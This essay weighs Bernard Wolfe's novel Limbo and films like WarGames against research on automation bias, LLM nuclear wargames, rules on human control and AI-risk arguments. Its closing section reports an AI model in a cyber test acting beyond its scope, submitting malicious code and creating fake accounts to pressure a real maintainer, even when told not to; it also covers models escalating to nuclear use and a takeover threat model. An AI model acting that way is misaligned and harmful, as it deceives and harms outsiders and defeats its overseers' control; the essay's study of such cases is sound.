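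Maven supports the generals' complaint in *Self Portrait*, but it does not take over the whole strategy. Officers could still come to delegate decisions to it out of habit. If a system produces targets a hundred times faster, the officers who approve them must either work much faster or cause delays that they will have to explain.

More computing does not always make a war easier to manage. American planners tried to run the Vietnam War with statistics and mathematical models and ended up with more reports than they could use, many of them false.

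### Do people obey the machine?

Nearly everyone in *Limbo* does what EMSIAC prints. Psychologists have studied a milder form of this behaviour called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults across nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). People with the least experience of AI distrusted it slightly too much, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

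In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

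In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
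| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, skill and other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Most people in both groups therefore kept their first answer when the machine was wrong. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may help but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjusted figures account for this difference.

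Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that too little trust was a more common problem than too much. But that figure may overstate how often participants rejected advice. The number of rounds they counted is about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice and there was no reason to switch.

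The experiment is a weak test of *Limbo* because its participants received advice, while Wolfe's soldiers receive orders. No superior was watching the participants, and none of them could be court-martialled for disagreeing. Kahn and colleagues recognize that an army whose operators have no automation bias could still get bad results if its procedures required them to trust an algorithm too much.

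Something like this contributed to two accidents with American Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an organization that relied on automatic settings by default. But overriding a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. *Limbo* has no scene in which the machine is right and the person who disobeys it is wrong.

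### Do game-playing machines become strategists?

Wolfe expected chess-playing machines to develop into military commanders. Chess programs never did, but researchers now test language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, in simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, and each model played one of them against a copy of itself.

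On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Unlike in chess, both sides moved at the same time, so a model had to choose its action before the other side's was revealed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Players threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

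GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost every one of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games. A tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

The 95% figure reflects the game's design as well as the players' behavior. Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins, so conceding is usually a bad move. The leaders' profiles also resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and no human players tried the same scenarios for comparison. As *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out, every game was in English. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

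*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose nuclear options much less often. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so 1.9% of the time. The scenarios were single questions with no territory to win, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

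Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. A general who consulted one of these models might get different advice by asking again, whereas EMSIAC's "statistical preferences" are steady enough for its opponent to play against. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

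Wolfe was right that people would try out game-playing machines as strategists, but wrong about what the machines would be like. Payne's models produced arguments about credibility and reputation in the language of Cold War strategists, whose books were probably in the models' training data. Payne says nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, though they may well influence the people who do.

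### What are the rules on human control?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said this in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. Since December 2024, American law has stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. None of these commitments comes with inspections, and they concern the decision itself, so a president could comply with them fully while relying on an AI system to assess what the enemy was doing.

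The rules for other weapons are looser. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

The United Nations has no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in voting against this one. Government experts have been drafting possible rules, and in their May 2025 text they ask states to reduce automation bias as far as possible.

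The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are in a dispute over who sets such limits. According to an April 2026 order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Defense Department had used Claude in military operations since 2024. In January 2026 the department asked to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department cancelled its contracts with the company.

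The appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation in August as retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety.

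Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three rulings that had favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon and Anthropic both say they want people involved. In February the Pentagon's spokesman said it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, and Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objects to letting a contractor enforce the limit. Its objection has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to argue about terms of service. But if the government alone sets the limits, it can loosen them without anyone else's agreement. Wolfe imagined a soldier refusing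 to serve the machine, but not a manufacturer refusing to supply it for some purposes.

### What did Wolfe get wrong about the technology?

Wolfe gave each side a single computer, but modern armed forces use many systems from many suppliers. Ukraine alone uses at least three (Delta, GisArta and Kropyva) to combine battlefield data. Armed forces can also change suppliers. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, six months after the designation, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

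EMSIAC also makes no ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a report or taking an airliner for a bomber. Its one flaw is that it cannot play alone. Wolfe left out plausible but wrong recommendations, the kind of error that automation bias makes dangerous. He also kept people in the cockpits, whereas a weapon that finds and attacks its own target has no pilot who could smash the printer and fly away.

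EMSIAC also doesn't guard itself, and no one else guards it. Real governments have taken more care. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter for the sudden loss of central command, the situation that defeats EMSIAC. In June 2026, a presidential memo barred American suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

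## How have these stories affected the debate about AI risk, and where does "Limbo" fit?

*WarGames* had a well-documented effect on American policy on computer security, but not on war computers. There is much less evidence that films have turned the public against autonomous weapons. *Limbo* has had too few readers to sway many people, so its place in the debate depends on its argument. It is about people who hand decisions to obedient machines, and is little help in thinking about machines that do things nobody wanted.

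### Did "WarGames" change American policy?

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later he brought it up at a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen. None of them had seen it, so he told them the plot. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed, leading on September 17, 1984, to NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

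Kaplan's account is good evidence that the film prompted the president's question, but weaker evidence that there would have been no directive without it. Vessey's answer shows that the danger already existed, and the film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had warned about it in the 1960s. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with the rapid growth of microelectronics and the merging of computing with telecommunications. Officials would probably have had to deal with both eventually.

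New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That is fair only with regard to hacking. Reagan had asked about the boy who breaks into the computer, and the directive is about protecting computers from people like him. Protection against hackers would not have solved the separate problem created by McKittrick's decision to take the missile crews out of the loop.

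### Do killer-robot films turn people against killer robots?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people. In an experiment described on the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction has this effect. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" affected people's answers.

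The phrase did not raise opposition, and neither did answering the film questions first, at least in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just been asked about films. This held only for the most devoted viewers.

Young and Carpenter conclude that the films have no measurable effect on most people, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their experiment supports. They randomized who answered the film questions first, but not who had spent years watching science fiction, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more. Asking about a film also only reminds people of it, and if *The Terminator* shaped public opinion in the 1980s, a reminder decades later might change nothing.

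The experiment is better evidence against the charge of scaremongering, because the campaigners' label did not have the effect their opponents feared. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey and concluded that campaigners were drawing on existing public concern rather than creating it. People also seem to care how well the weapons work. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, another survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control.

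Films may affect what people can imagine more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. When asked to describe a very bad future with AI, many students first thought of *The Terminator*, and about a third used a film title as shorthand instead of describing anything. Their good futures, such as better healthcare and safer streets, were less detailed. Most students did not expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the same problems might occur. One student's bad future came from the animated film *WALL-E*, in which robots do everything and people are no longer useful. That future is closer than Skynet to the worry that *Limbo* raises.

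### Why do AI researchers complain about Skynet?

Researchers on both sides of the argument about AI risk dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, think it makes a remote danger look real. In their 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the danger very seriously, has nearly the opposite complaint. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he objected to Hollywood plots in which machines become conscious and start to hate people. He thinks the danger comes from competence, because a capable machine with the wrong objective can do terrible harm without consciousness or hatred.

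Russell's complaint fits Ellison's vengeful computer better than it fits Skynet, which acts in self-defence in the sequel. A system that defends itself because it cannot do its job once switched off is close to what Russell worries about. But people probably remember the robot with the red eyes, which makes the problem look like one of metal bodies and bad intentions.

James Cameron still defends the warning. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in 2023. In a *Rolling Stone* interview in August 2025, he said there was still a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if countries combined AI with weapons systems, including nuclear ones. They might do so, he explained, because decisions in war have to be made so quickly that it might take a superintelligence to keep up, and because people are fallible and have already come close to starting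 nuclear wars by mistake. Wolfe's generals make much the same case for EMSIAC in *Self Portrait*. Cameron now starts his warning with the delegation of military decisions to machines, which the first *Terminator* film passes over in a few words.

### What if the machines do as they are told?

Two different arguments about AI risk tend to get mixed up in talk about Skynet. In one of them no machine has to disobey anybody. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the nearest current version of it, and it runs roughly like this:

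1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people steer them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI will increasingly replace people in these roles, because firms and states that hold back will lose to those that do not.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people will have less influence over them, and the institutions will drift away from what people want.
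5. Trouble in one institution will spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to weaken the laws that restrain them.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as partial evidence for the fourth step. Such states depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This gives the argument some historical support, although even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army.

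EMSIAC fits this argument because it does what its makers built it to do. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a government has to keep its soldiers and police reasonably content, since they can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows it, and that automation weakens this check. Martine's desertion is a refusal of this kind. But *Limbo* offers only limited support for the idea that human soldiers are a safeguard, because EMSIAC's forces consist entirely of people and nearly all of them obey. The check works only when enough people use it, and Wolfe doubted that they would.

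The main objection is that the argument leaves out people's reactions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls such scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He notes that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies argue, organize and fight over new technology. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause social upheaval before the technology does, and calls this a "social singularity".

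Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another. For example, people might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies could use their growing profits to influence the state. Jedlička is right that this is not inevitable, but he shows only that the future could go several ways, some of which may be worse.

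Wolfe's Immob is the kind of social reaction that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios, and it ends in a second war.

*Limbo* does not support the last step, however. Both EMSIACs stop, and afterwards people are back in charge and behave no better. Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the systems they depend on. Wolfe's characters never quite reach that point, because their machines still need people.

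### What if a machine pursues something nobody intended?

The other argument is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Wiener gave an early version in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), published twelve years after *Limbo*. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. He thought a goal-seeking machine was dangerous in the same way, because it delivers what people asked for and not what they should have asked for. His own example was a machine that plays war games. It will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmers have included survival in the definition of victory.

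Colossus fits this warning well. Its makers asked for peace and got it, but the machine also became their dictator. EMSIAC could fit too, since it tries to win even when this does ruinous harm to its own side. But Wolfe did not develop the idea, and he never says whether EMSIAC's makers had defined winning badly.

Skynet needs a further step, because extermination was not a careless version of anything its makers requested. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, supply one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

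1. Companies are trying to build AI that is much more capable than people at nearly everything.
2. Engineers do not write such systems line by line. They train them, and do not fully understand the result.
3. Training that rewards good behaviour can therefore produce aims that match it only loosely, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that now leads them to artificial sweeteners.
4. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere.
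5. A system far more capable than people would win a conflict with them.

The fourth step is a reply to LeCun and Zador, since it does not require the machine to have an urge to dominate. Critics mostly dispute the third step. They argue that AI companies, unlike evolution, can test a model, find faults and train it again, and that today's models usually do roughly what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such checks have to work before a system becomes too powerful to correct, and that good behaviour in a weak system may not last in a strong one. Nobody can settle this by experiment in advance, but tests can show whether present models already behave in ways their makers did not intend.

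### Is blaming the machine always an excuse?

The scapegoat argument is that people blame EMSIAC for orders they chose to obey. A serious objection is that if a machine does harm nobody ordered, blaming it is not simply an excuse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, encountered a real case.

UK AISI was testing whether AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In nine of its 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that nobody had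 instructed the model to deceive anyone and that it did so as a by-product of pursuing the task.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the people it targeted for part of the exercise, as its descriptions of them suggested. The researchers recreated the situation with no connection to the real internet and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it attacked every time, even with all sixteen. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts.

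When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model also often gave reasons that did not support its answer, and every clearly invalid reason the researchers counted favoured the view that he was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", though they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. Unlike WOPR, which could not tell a game from a war, Mythos 5 could often give the right answer but went ahead anyway.

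This is misalignment, but it resembles Colossus more than Skynet. The model was trying to finish the task people had given it, and nothing in these results suggests a plan against humanity. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Newer Claude models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. This makes it harder to answer Yudkowsky and Soares with test results.

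A defender of Wolfe would reply that people chose the conditions of the test. AISI's staff gave the models internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do at their most capable. They did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone and had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

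The reply is right about responsibility, but it does not fully explain what happened. Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, and other models did so less often under similar conditions. The model itself was therefore part of the cause, and Anthropic, which trained it, is responsible for that part. Wolfe's soldiers could also read each order before they obeyed it, whereas AISI learned of the attack after the model had acted, from an alert about unusual network traffic. The staff stopped the test within an hour, but their chance to refuse had come earlier, when they decided what the model would be able to reach.

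Wiener had seen the temptation that Wolfe described. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that some people admire machines partly because they want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to a device they do not fully understand. This is compatible with his warning about literal goals in the same book, because a machine can do something nobody wanted and the people who switched it on can still use that as an excuse. AISI mostly did not make this excuse. It published its own mistakes along with the model's behaviour, and it now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.
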